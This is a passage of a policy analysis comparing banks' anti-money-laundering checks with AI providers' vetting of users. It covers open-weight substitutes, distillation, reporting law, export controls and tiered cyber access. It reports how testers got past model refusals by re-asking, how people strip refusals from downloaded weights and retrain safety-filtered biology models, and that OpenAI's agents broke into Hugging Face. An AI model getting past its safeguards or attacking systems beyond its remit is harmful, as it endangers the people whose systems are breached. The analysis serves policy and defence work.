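On average, the monitor misses one malicious user in the general service and 0.1 in the tier, but a malicious user in the tier can do more harm. If they can do more than ten times as much damage as one in the general service, the tier accounts for most of the harm from missed users, even though it has only a hundredth as many accounts.

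Because the tier is small, a provider could reduce that risk by making the monitor more sensitive there and accepting false alerts for 1 percent of innocent accounts instead of 0.1 percent. That would produce about 100 false alerts, or roughly 50 hours of work. The same setting in the general service would produce about 10,000, which would take one analyst two and a half years.

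## Cheap substitute models: what refusing a user achieves when others will serve them

The comparison's fifth premise is that if one bank turns the machinery dealer away, other banks have to ask for the same documents. But an AI user whom one provider refuses may get similar help the same day from a model available without any documents.

### Why it hurts to lose a bank

More than 200 countries and territories have committed to FATF's standards. They apply the standards unevenly, and a determined criminal can find a careless bank, but the search takes time and money.

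A refused customer also can't do without a bank for long. Someone with $5 million in cash can spend it on groceries and used cars, but to buy a house or pay a foreign supplier they usually have to deposit it first. Banks therefore check most large criminal fortunes at some point, unless the owner pays someone to get around the checks. Professional launderers charge a commission for this, so the controls cost criminals money even when they fail.

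A user refused by an AI provider is in a much better position than a customer refused by a bank. AI providers share no binding standard for whom to refuse, and a program or laboratory procedure works equally well whichever model wrote it. A thief who gets a working attack from a second model no longer needs the provider that refused.

### Models without accounts

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The user has no account that a provider could close, and nobody else logs their use. They can also leave out the classifiers that a provider would run alongside the model.

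The remaining safeguard is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, which people who have the parameters can often undo, though they may not need to. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, and that the testers got past this by asking again. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from AISI's US counterpart, CAISI, reports that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack on the software inside the Chrome browser.

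A developer also can't withdraw a model after publishing it. If testers discover a dangerous ability a month later, the copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

Large open-weight models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). At one byte each, the parameters would fill the memory of about 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Most people would have to rent such a machine or pay a company that already runs the model, and that company can close their accounts. But a refused user can choose among many such companies in many countries, and the need for large machines doesn't last. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year.

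### How far behind are they?

The best open-weight models are still weaker than the best closed ones, whose parameters the developers keep private. Evaluators usually express the gap as a time lag. They find the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and compare the two release dates.

Several groups did this in 2026. Besides the AISI and CAISI evaluations, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result. The best figure for biology comes from a company blog post, LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3*, which found Kimi K3 close to Claude Opus 4.6 on nearly all the company's tests of drug research and biological data analysis.

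| Subject | Evaluator | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | Epoch AI, May | Best available since January | 4 on average |
| Overall | CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Overall | CAISI, via Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| Cyber | AISI, summer | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Cyber | CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| Cyber | Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
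| Biology | LatchBio, summer | Kimi K3 | About 5 |

These figures don't show a clear trend. AISI's cyber gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and then narrowed, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the overall gap as slightly wider than in October 2025. Open models were probably four to eight months behind in 2026.

A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability, because closed models improved so quickly. In April 2026, AISI measured some of its largest jumps ever, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its results can't predict whether open models will make similar jumps. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known browser flaw into an attack. The strongest closed models achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, in 20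 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

The same evaluators had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-run company, but it might be able to break into the many small organisations that are not well run.

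Developers' own scores can make a model look stronger than broader measures do. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, released in August, scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known software flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI's broader cyber index put the model six to seven months behind. The index is probably the better guide to what an attacker would lose by switching, since a real attack takes more than one skill.

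The evidence on biology is thinner. Vals AI, which also tests models, counted 74 failed attempts by Kimi K3 on a biology benchmark, compared with 56 each for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. However, Vals AI counts a provider's refusals as failures, so the comparison may understate the closed models' knowledge of biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested 52 models on dangerous biology questions. The most cautious models refused nearly all the questions, and no open-weight model came close to that rate.

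The specialised tools that design proteins and genomes are often openly available, so users don't need a substitute. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, in which 61.5 percent of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open source. Some developers have tried to publish safer versions. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of the DNA they trained it on, but other researchers later trained it further on 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity.

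### Training on a rival's answers

Open developers can catch up partly by distilling closed models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Without these answers, the developer would have to get worked examples from human experts or its own expensive experiments.

Weak vetting can improve the substitutes through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Three Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for their own models. If they publish those models, anyone Anthropic refuses can use them.

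On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on distillation by China-based AI companies. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists the accused companies as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to CyberScoop, the agencies described distillation involving billions of tokens across millions of exchanges and called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* notes that the agencies also accepted distillation as a legitimate research technique.

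China's Ministry of Commerce disputes such charges. Responding to accusations about Kimi K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, it denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which show increasingly sophisticated use of US models' outputs. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees this as the main reason the gap with US models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that model's results more simply, by saying that Z.ai is very good at its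 job.

The people who call distillation one factor among several in the progress of open models are probably right. If open models got nearly all their capabilities from distillation, they should be weakest where closed models refuse to answer, because there would be less to copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor cyber results. But CAISI found the opposite pattern in GLM-5.2, which was about six months behind overall and only four months behind in cyber. If distillation is only one factor, stopping it would widen the gap between open and closed models without making the substitutes disappear.

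Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, was more hopeful in April, arguing that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as US companies get better at detecting distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Better detection may hold back later models, but it can't weaken one that people have already downloaded.

### A formula for displacement

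When a refused user moves to another source that serves the same end, the refusal has displaced the misuse without preventing it. A simple formula gives the number of people a refusal actually stops:

misuse prevented = users refused × share who find no adequate substitute

Suppose a provider refuses 100 people who all intend harm. If 30 of them find an adequate substitute, the refusals stop the other 70. If open models then catch up and 90 find one, the same checks at the same cost stop only 10. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured what share of any real group of attackers finds a substitute.

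Nearly every refused user who wants help that last year's models could give will find a substitute, while someone who needs an ability that only the newest closed model has may find none. A provider therefore gains very little by checking users' identity for tasks that a freely downloadable model does equally well. It gains most by restricting abilities that open models lack, and it has to keep revising the list of restricted abilities as open models improve.

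The substitutes are cheaper, by AISI's estimates. A long attempt on the simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far.

The formula's weakness is that it counts a substitute as either "adequate" or useless. Suppose 20 of the 100 people would have succeeded with the closed model, and the substitute halves each person's chance of success. Ninety people switch, and 9 of them succeed. The refusals have cut successful attacks by more than half, from 20 to 9, but the formula counts only 10 percent of the people as stopped.

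Real substitutes do seem to be worse in this way. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the long attack scenarios, often completing the early stages and then failing to build on them. A skilled intruder could take over where the model got stuck, but a novice probably couldn't.

Skill and hardware matter for the same reason. Someone who can type a question into a chatbot may not know how to rent a server, install a model and remove its refusals. But companies that host open models handle the server and installation, and people publish versions with the refusals already removed, so this obstacle mostly stops people who won't take the time to find these options.

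The formula also leaves out time. A person who has to wait six months for an open model to catch up counts as having found a substitute, but defenders may have spent those months fixing the flaws that person hoped to exploit.

Software makers have to deliver repairs quickly, because a repair can also show attackers where the flaw was. An October 2026 report on Epoch AI's list describes how GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users, and the attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. Delaying access to frontier models does little to help a software maker that takes weeks to deliver a repair it has already published.

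### Is it worth refusing anyone?

Some people conclude that gating (any restriction on who may use a model) is futile. Tech Times' *AI Export Controls Fail Their First Real Test* (2026) points out that GLM-5.2 launched one day after the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anyone could download the new model, and no export order could restrict it. According to the article, GLM-5.2 also matched or approached leading US models on the cyber skills that had justified the order.

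The timing was awkward for the government, but the claim about skills is too strong. On the browser tasks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4, Claude Opus 4.8 at 38.1 and Mythos Preview at 57.2. An attacker who lost access to the strongest model that day and switched to GLM-5.2 got a much weaker assistant.

A better version of the argument concerns honest users. Since attackers are rare, most people whom a provider refuses mean no harm. If 5 of every 100 refused users are malicious and 90 percent of them find a substitute, the provider stops on average one attacker for every 190 innocent people it refuses. Most of the innocent users can switch too, so substitutes reduce the harm of refusals as well as the benefit. But some work for companies that forbid Chinese models, or need an ability that only the best model has, and they may lose more than a criminal who is willing to use any substitute.

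Defenders use open models against real attacks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more.

Attackers also use substitute models. Axios mentions that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. The case shows that an attacker found open tools adequate, but it doesn't show that a provider had refused this attacker first.

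AISI thinks that restricting the best models gives defenders who have access to them a few months to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Z.ai itself acted on a modest version of this idea when it held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, keep their restrictions in place indefinitely. Two weeks is enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but a hospital that has to replace old equipment would need years.

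The argument from delay is strong for software, because its makers can issue fixes in the meantime, but much weaker for biology. Governments could use the time to tighten DNA screening or stockpile medicines, but they rarely work that fast.

This is why Feldman and colleagues want limits on open release. They accept that a published model bypasses their whole scheme, and conclude that the biological tools it covers "must not be made open source". They suggest that the US government could make this a condition of research funding, or put the most capable tools under export controls. They expect such measures to slow, but not stop, the spread of the riskiest tools. They also want platforms to share lists of users they have excluded, so that a refused user can't simply move to another.

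Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk at SaferAI, would apply a similar limit more broadly. According to The Next Web, he considers Delangue's optimism overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities at all.

People who oppose limits can point to real losses. AISI, which takes the risks seriously, notes that open models let users keep their data private, adapt a model to a special task, and rely on it without fearing that the provider will change or withdraw it. Some safety research is possible only with access to a model's parameters. A US limit also would not legally bind Z.ai or Moonshot, and the survey that Chan and colleagues cite found biological AI tools in 76 countries.

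Limits therefore look most sensible for a small class of new biological tools. Few people need them, many of their developers depend on public money, and delay alone achieves little. Limits look much less sensible for general models that are good at programming, because a government would have to restrict one of the most useful things AI does, and foreign developers would probably keep publishing. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes some movement toward limits in biology without any ban, with a growing number of companies selling biological design through websites while keeping the underlying models to themselves.

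### Hawala brokers and private wallets

Banks have never been the only way to move money, so FATF has had to deal with substitutes. The oldest is informal transfer, often called hawala. A worker in Dubai gives cash to a broker, who messages a partner in Karachi, who pays the worker's family out of his own cash. No money crosses the border at that point. The brokers settle up later through transfers in the other direction, shipments of goods or an ordinary bank payment. Most customers are honest and use hawala because it is cheap and reaches places without a bank.

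After the September 2001 attacks, FATF told countries to license or register these brokers and hold them to the same rules as other money transfer companies. The results were poor. In a 2013 study of hawala, FATF found that supervising the brokers was still a major challenge, and blamed this partly on the authorities' lack of resources and commitment.

The rules did let prosecutors charge someone who had passed money to a terrorist. Faisal Shahzad, who tried to set off a car bomb in New York's Times Square in 2010, had received $7,000 in cash from a man on Long Island who ran an unlicensed money transfer business. The man apparently knew nothing of the plot, but he pleaded guilty to running the business. The law did not stop the attack, which failed because Shahzad had built the bomb badly.

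Self-hosted wallets are a closer match for open-weight models. A person with such a wallet keeps the secret keys to their cryptocurrency on their own device, so no company can refuse them an account or freeze it. In 2019 FATF extended its rules to exchanges and other companies that hold or transfer cryptocurrency for customers, but not to the wallets themselves. When a customer sends coins to a self-hosted wallet, the exchange has to collect details of the sender and recipient. The rules don't cover two people who deal directly from their own wallets, because no company is involved.

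Countries have been slow to implement even this. In its 2025 review, FATF found that fewer than a third of the jurisdictions it had assessed were largely compliant with its cryptocurrency rules.

Still, the approach can work very well when a criminal wants to spend the money. Hackers stole about 120,000 bitcoin from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016, and most of it stayed in a self-hosted wallet for years. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so investigators could trace the part that moved, some of which went to exchanges that had checked their customers' identities. In 2022 the US Justice Department arrested two people and seized more than 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion.

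AI has no public ledger of what people do with downloaded models, and users don't have to convert a model's answer into anything else before using it. The companies that rent out computing power are the nearest equivalent of the exchanges, because someone who wants to run Kimi K3 will usually need to rent from one. They could check customers who rent large machines, much as Egan and Heim proposed for training, but they would miss anyone whose model fits on a home computer. DNA companies may still catch a would-be attacker who has used an open model in private when that person places an order, but someone who has used one to write an attack on a hospital's server doesn't need to order anything.

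## The public institutions and legal rules that stand behind banks

The comparison's sixth premise is that public institutions support banks. The machinery dealer's bank needed only a suspicion to file its report. Investigators would work out whether there had been a crime, and the law protected the bank if its suspicion was wrong. AI providers make similar judgements with much less support.

### What the dealer's bank can count on

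An American bank sends its report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US financial intelligence unit. FinCEN puts it in a database that police and prosecutors can search, where it may match another bank's report on the textile wholesaler.

If the dealer finds out and sues, a federal statute, 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(3), protects the bank and its staff from liability for reporting a possible crime, even if they broke a promise of confidentiality. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the bank must have suspected a crime in good faith. One court required this in *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), but another did not in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999). The same statute forbids the bank from telling the dealer about the report, because a dealer who knew could hide the remaining money.

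The bank can also ask other banks for information. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks registered with FinCEN exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. The bank doesn't have to decide for itself who is a terrorist, because it can check the Treasury's sanctions lists.

Finally, supervisors examine the bank's checks and can punish it for bad ones. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty over weak controls that had let criminals launder hundreds of millions of dollars, and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Supervision also helps careful banks, because passing an examination gives them some evidence that their checks were adequate.

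### Reports about models, not customers

AI developers have reporting duties, but these mostly concern what goes wrong with a model. California passed a law imposing such duties in 2025. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the US House in July 2026, would create a federal version.

| | Bank's suspicious activity report | California's law | FRONTIER Act (pending) |
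|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspected crime, usually involving $5,000 or more | Serious incident with a model | Serious incident with a model |
| Usual deadline | 30 days, or 60 if the bank has no suspect | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Urgent cases | Immediate phone call to the police | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Usual recipient | FinCEN | State emergency services office | Commerce Department |

The FRONTIER Act's list of incidents covers theft of a model's parameters, loss of control over a model, some kinds of deception by a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Suppose a provider's analyst realises that a user has been collecting the pieces of a dangerous laboratory procedure. The dealer's bank had to report at the equivalent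 stage, but the provider would have nothing to report under the Act, because the model has worked normally and nobody has been harmed yet.

Other pending bills take the same approach. The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain developers to report to the Commerce Department, which could pass information to intelligence agencies and the police, according to the office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Moran. The US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* aims to improve tracking of safety and security incidents. These bills are more like the rules for reporting aviation accidents than the rules for reporting suspicious customers, but they could still help the government learn how safeguards fail.

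The FRONTIER Act contains one familiar part of customer due diligence, but applies it to the developers. A large privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it, a stricter threshold than the 25 percent the Treasury uses for a bank's customers.

### Whether to call the police

A provider that suspects a particular user therefore has to decide for itself whether to tell anyone. In the best-known case, OpenAI's automated system flagged messages from the suspect in an early 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, months before the attack. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, some employees saw signs of real violence and urged the company to alert the police. The company decided against it, and its chief executive later apologised.

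*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) points out that US and Canadian law allow, but don't require, a company to give the authorities personal information in an emergency. The US provision covers a danger of death or serious injury, which fits an explicit threat much better than a series of odd questions about virology. The law protecting banks is broader and covers any possible crime.

Providers sometimes report users voluntarily. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two cases in six weeks. In August, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic told the San Francisco police four days later. The man told a newspaper he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. In the other case, a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office. Brinsa objects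 that Anthropic has published no threshold for such reports, so users can't know what would trigger one.

A legal duty to report would fix that, but it could easily make things worse. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* argues that companies would report too much, to be safe, leaving police to sort through large numbers of ambiguous conversations. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police already knew about the shooter's mental-health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chat.

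This objection is strong against a broad duty, especially since nearly all of a monitor's alerts are false when attackers are rare, but it is weaker against a narrow one. Congress could limit the duty to users of the most dangerous capabilities, or protect providers that report in good faith without requiring them to report. US law similarly requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse and limits their liability when they do. But reviewers can usually recognise such images, while a dangerous virologist is much harder to recognise.

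The ban on warning the customer also has no equivalent for AI providers. They are therefore freer to explain a refusal, which helps honest users, but they could also alert a guilty one by mistake.

### Sharing, lists and supervision

Providers share some of what they learn about misuse. Anthropic (2026) says that over eight months it passed intelligence about malicious users of Claude to the authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed an agreement to exchange information about threats and weaknesses.

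AI providers, however, have no equivalent of section 314(b). The nearest law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Roll Call reported in June that political objections had held up its long-term renewal, and that a draft AI bill would extend it through fiscal 2035. The law suits technical evidence, such as the addresses an attacker uses, but is poorly suited to sharing the name of a biologist who asked worrying questions. If providers drew up a shared list of excluded users, as Feldman and colleagues want, they would risk lawsuits from people on the list, and antitrust lawyers tend to be suspicious when competitors agree to refuse the same customer.

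Sanctions lists are the one support that a US AI provider has in almost the same form as a bank, because sanctions bind every US company. But the lists help only if the provider knows the user's real name, and they include only people the government already knows about, so a graduate student with a grievance won't be on them.

No US supervisor examines how AI providers vet their customers. The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent organisations to assess the largest developers at least every six months. But the bill doesn't list customer checks among the things a developer's safety framework must cover, so assessors would have little to measure those checks against. The EU's AI Office can fine developers of the most capable models for poor risk management, but it has no detailed standard for vetting users either.

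### Eighteen days in June

A government without settled rules for access can still intervene directly, as the US government did in June 2026 with its export control order on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that all eight other models the company tested, including a small one of its own, could produce the same demonstration.

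The Commerce Department acted largely alone. Its export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the power to issue the order. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* was more doubtful. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreign nationals from every country. Its legal theory also required that letting someone use a model count as releasing the technology to them. But a user only sends and receives text, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department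 could reply that users can partly copy a model through distillation, but its rules say that potential access to technology isn't a release.

The partial reversal on 26 June is more relevant to the comparison with banks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department's letter lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 only for organisations named in an annex and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to change the list "at any time". AFP's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) describes the approved organisations as a small group of US cybersecurity firms.

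A sanctions list names the people a bank must refuse, and the bank uses its own judgement about everybody else. A list of approved customers can keep out dangerous people nobody has identified yet, but it keeps out nearly all the honest ones too. It also requires officials to choose a company's customers, which bank supervisors don't attempt for ordinary accounts.

Anthropic promised to report malicious activity as part of the terms for lifting the controls on 30 June, but this promise rests on a letter to one company, not on a law. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic says it agreed to tell officials about significant jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards) and "misuse patterns", which suggests it would report general trends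 more than named customers.

In the government's defence, a statute can take years, and officials who believe a dangerous capability has escaped its safeguards need to act within hours. Courts can freeze a bank account quickly for the same reason. The order's real weaknesses were its lack of detailed reasons and its reach far beyond anyone under suspicion. Even Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is fair, transparent and set out in law.

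### How well the system works for banks

Copying all these institutions for AI would be expensive, so it matters whether they work in banking. The evidence that they do is weaker than their size would suggest.

According to FinCEN, US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. Most of them probably led to nothing. For a 2018 report, the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports in one year. Among the banks that kept track, the median share of reports that investigators followed up on was 4 percent. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that investigators took up about 10 percent of European reports, and that the share had hardly changed since 2006.

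The 4 percent figure understates how useful the reports are, because an investigator who finds one in FinCEN's database doesn't have to contact the bank. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office estimated that more than 72 percent of the relevant staff at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports in the previous few years. Both findings can be true if most investigators use reports but only a minority of the reports banks file help anyone.

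Estimates of recovered money are bleaker. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) combined earlier studies and estimated that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7 percent of the world's economic output, and that the authorities had seized or frozen less than 1 percent of this, probably about 0.2 percent. *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (Pol, 2020) puts the effect of anti-money laundering policy on criminal finances at less than 0.1 percent, and the cost of compliance at more than a hundred times what the authorities recover.

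These figures are very rough. Nobody can observe the total amount of criminal money, so the UNODC relied on other people's estimates, and its range for laundering was 2.1 to 4 percent of output. Pol divided recoveries by a similar guess and took compliance costs from industry surveys. Recovered money is also an incomplete measure of success, because it leaves out convictions, the fees criminals pay to launderers, and crimes never attempted. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) examined countries' official evaluations of their controls and found that hardly any had seriously tried to measure such effects. Pol is probably right that the system recovers very little, but nobody has shown how much crime it prevents.

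For AI, the number of reports matters more than the recovery rate, because knowledge obtained from a provider can't be recovered. Banks file millions of reports because they risk enormous fines for reporting too little and almost nothing for reporting too much. This supports CIGI's warning about over-reporting. Reports from AI providers would contain people's private conversations instead of their payments.

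Honest customers are also harmed when banks close accounts that seem more trouble than they are worth. In 2024, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee reported that eight banks had closed more than 140,000 business accounts in a year, or 2.7 percent of the total. Many had ordinary causes, such as missing paperwork or an inactive account, so the figure is an upper limit on closures caused by financial crime controls. Charities that work in war zones have particular trouble. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two thirds of US nonprofits working abroad reported difficulties with banks.

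The ban on warning suspects makes these losses harder to put right, because a bank that has filed a report often won't explain why it is closing an account. A security researcher who lost access to an AI model with no explanation would have the same problem. No such ban applies to AI providers yet, and lawmakers who copy the banking rules should think carefully before including it.

### Banking rules in a negligence case

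People also use the banking comparison to argue about what providers legally owe victims of misuse. Suppose the hospital whose patient files were stolen sues the provider whose model wrote the backup program. The hospital would have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the loss. Its lawyers might argue that a bank would have checked such a customer.

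But a bank probably wouldn't have owed the hospital anything either, because banks owe their anti-money-laundering duties under the Bank Secrecy Act to the government. In *AmSouth Bank v. Dale* (2004), which arose from a fraudster's looting of several insurance companies, a federal appeals court said that the Act gives private people no right to sue. The victims of a Ponzi scheme argued instead, in *In re Agape Litigation* (2010), that Bank of America had been negligent in ignoring the warning signs that the Act requires banks to look for. The court refused to base a duty of care on the Act's monitoring requirements when the Act allows no private claim.

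Most exceptions depend on what the bank knew. In *Lerner v. Fleet Bank* (2006), a federal appeals court applying New York law let a negligence claim proceed because the money was in a lawyer's trust accounts and the banks had clear signs that the lawyer was misusing it. In 2023, a federal judge in New York let women whom Jeffrey Epstein had abused proceed with negligence claims against JPMorgan and Deutsche Bank. The women alleged that the banks had gone beyond routine banking for a customer they knew to be dangerous. JPMorgan settled for $290 million and Deutsche Bank for $75 million.

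A bank's due diligence file can also become evidence against it. In *Coquina Investments v. TD Bank* (2014), an appeals court upheld a $67 million verdict for an investor in a Florida lawyer's Ponzi scheme. The bank's form had rated the lawyer's firm as high-risk. The investor had sued the bank for assisting a fraud, which requires proof of knowledge, rather than for negligence. An AI provider could face similar evidence if its classifiers had repeatedly flagged an attacker's account and nobody had reviewed the flags. It would have less protection than a bank, because the law generally keeps suspicious activity reports out of private lawsuits but gives no such protection to a provider's internal warnings.

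A claimant who cites banking as the standard for reasonable access control is therefore relying on a regulatory duty that courts have mostly declined to treat as a civil duty, even for the banks subject to it. The Act doesn't apply to an AI provider, so the hospital couldn't argue that the provider had broken it.

But the banking cases don't settle what a court would decide about AI. Most of them concern people who lost money, and courts are generally more willing to find a duty of care when somebody suffers physical harm. A provider whose model helped someone release a pathogen couldn't safely rely on *Agape*.

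Banking practice could also help a claimant who has established a duty by other means. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held these owners responsible because reliable sets were available at small cost. By the same reasoning, a claimant could cite banks to rebut a provider's claim that it is impossible to check the identity of millions of remote customers, keep records and have people review alerts.

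That argument shows only that the steps are feasible. The hospital would still have to prove that the steps would have prevented the theft. The provider could answer that an honest-looking request for a backup program would have passed any bank's checks, or that the thief could have used an open-weight model. The verified access programmes that other AI providers already run would usually be better evidence of what is reasonable than bank practice, because they deal with the same capabilities.

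Congress could settle much of this argument by statute. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were discussing a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under the duty as described, a developer would answer to the government, as a bank does under the Bank Secrecy Act. The banking cases suggest that if senators also want injured people to be able to sue, they should write that into the law explicitly.

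## Which elements of tiered due diligence survive

None of the six premises holds for AI exactly as it does for banks. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless vet people seeking access to their models' strongest cybersecurity capabilities, and both revised their rules in the second half of 2026. Those rules are the best evidence so far of which parts of banks' due diligence an AI provider can adopt.

### What the two companies check

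Anyone can ask the companies' ordinary models to review code or patch a known flaw. Most other security work runs into safeguards, which Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls conservative. Professionals often need more help than these safeguards allow. Some need exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system, because software makers may not take a flaw seriously until they see it exploited. Others do penetration testing, trying to break into an organisation's network at its request.

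OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the two levels of the company's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue removes the separate safeguards that screen requests to some general models, so defenders can analyse malware or investigate a break-in with fewer interruptions. Daybreak Red adds models trained by OpenAI for security work, which refuse much less often.

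OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users and 2.0 percent for Blue customers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0 percent. Blue hardly matters for these requests because the model itself still refuses them. The test doesn't cover the everyday defensive work that Blue is meant for.

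OpenAI asks applicants who they are, what security work they do and how they will use the models. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. In August, OpenAI described both levels as open to approved individuals, but individuals can now apply only for Blue, and OpenAI limits Red to organisations, with a few exceptions.

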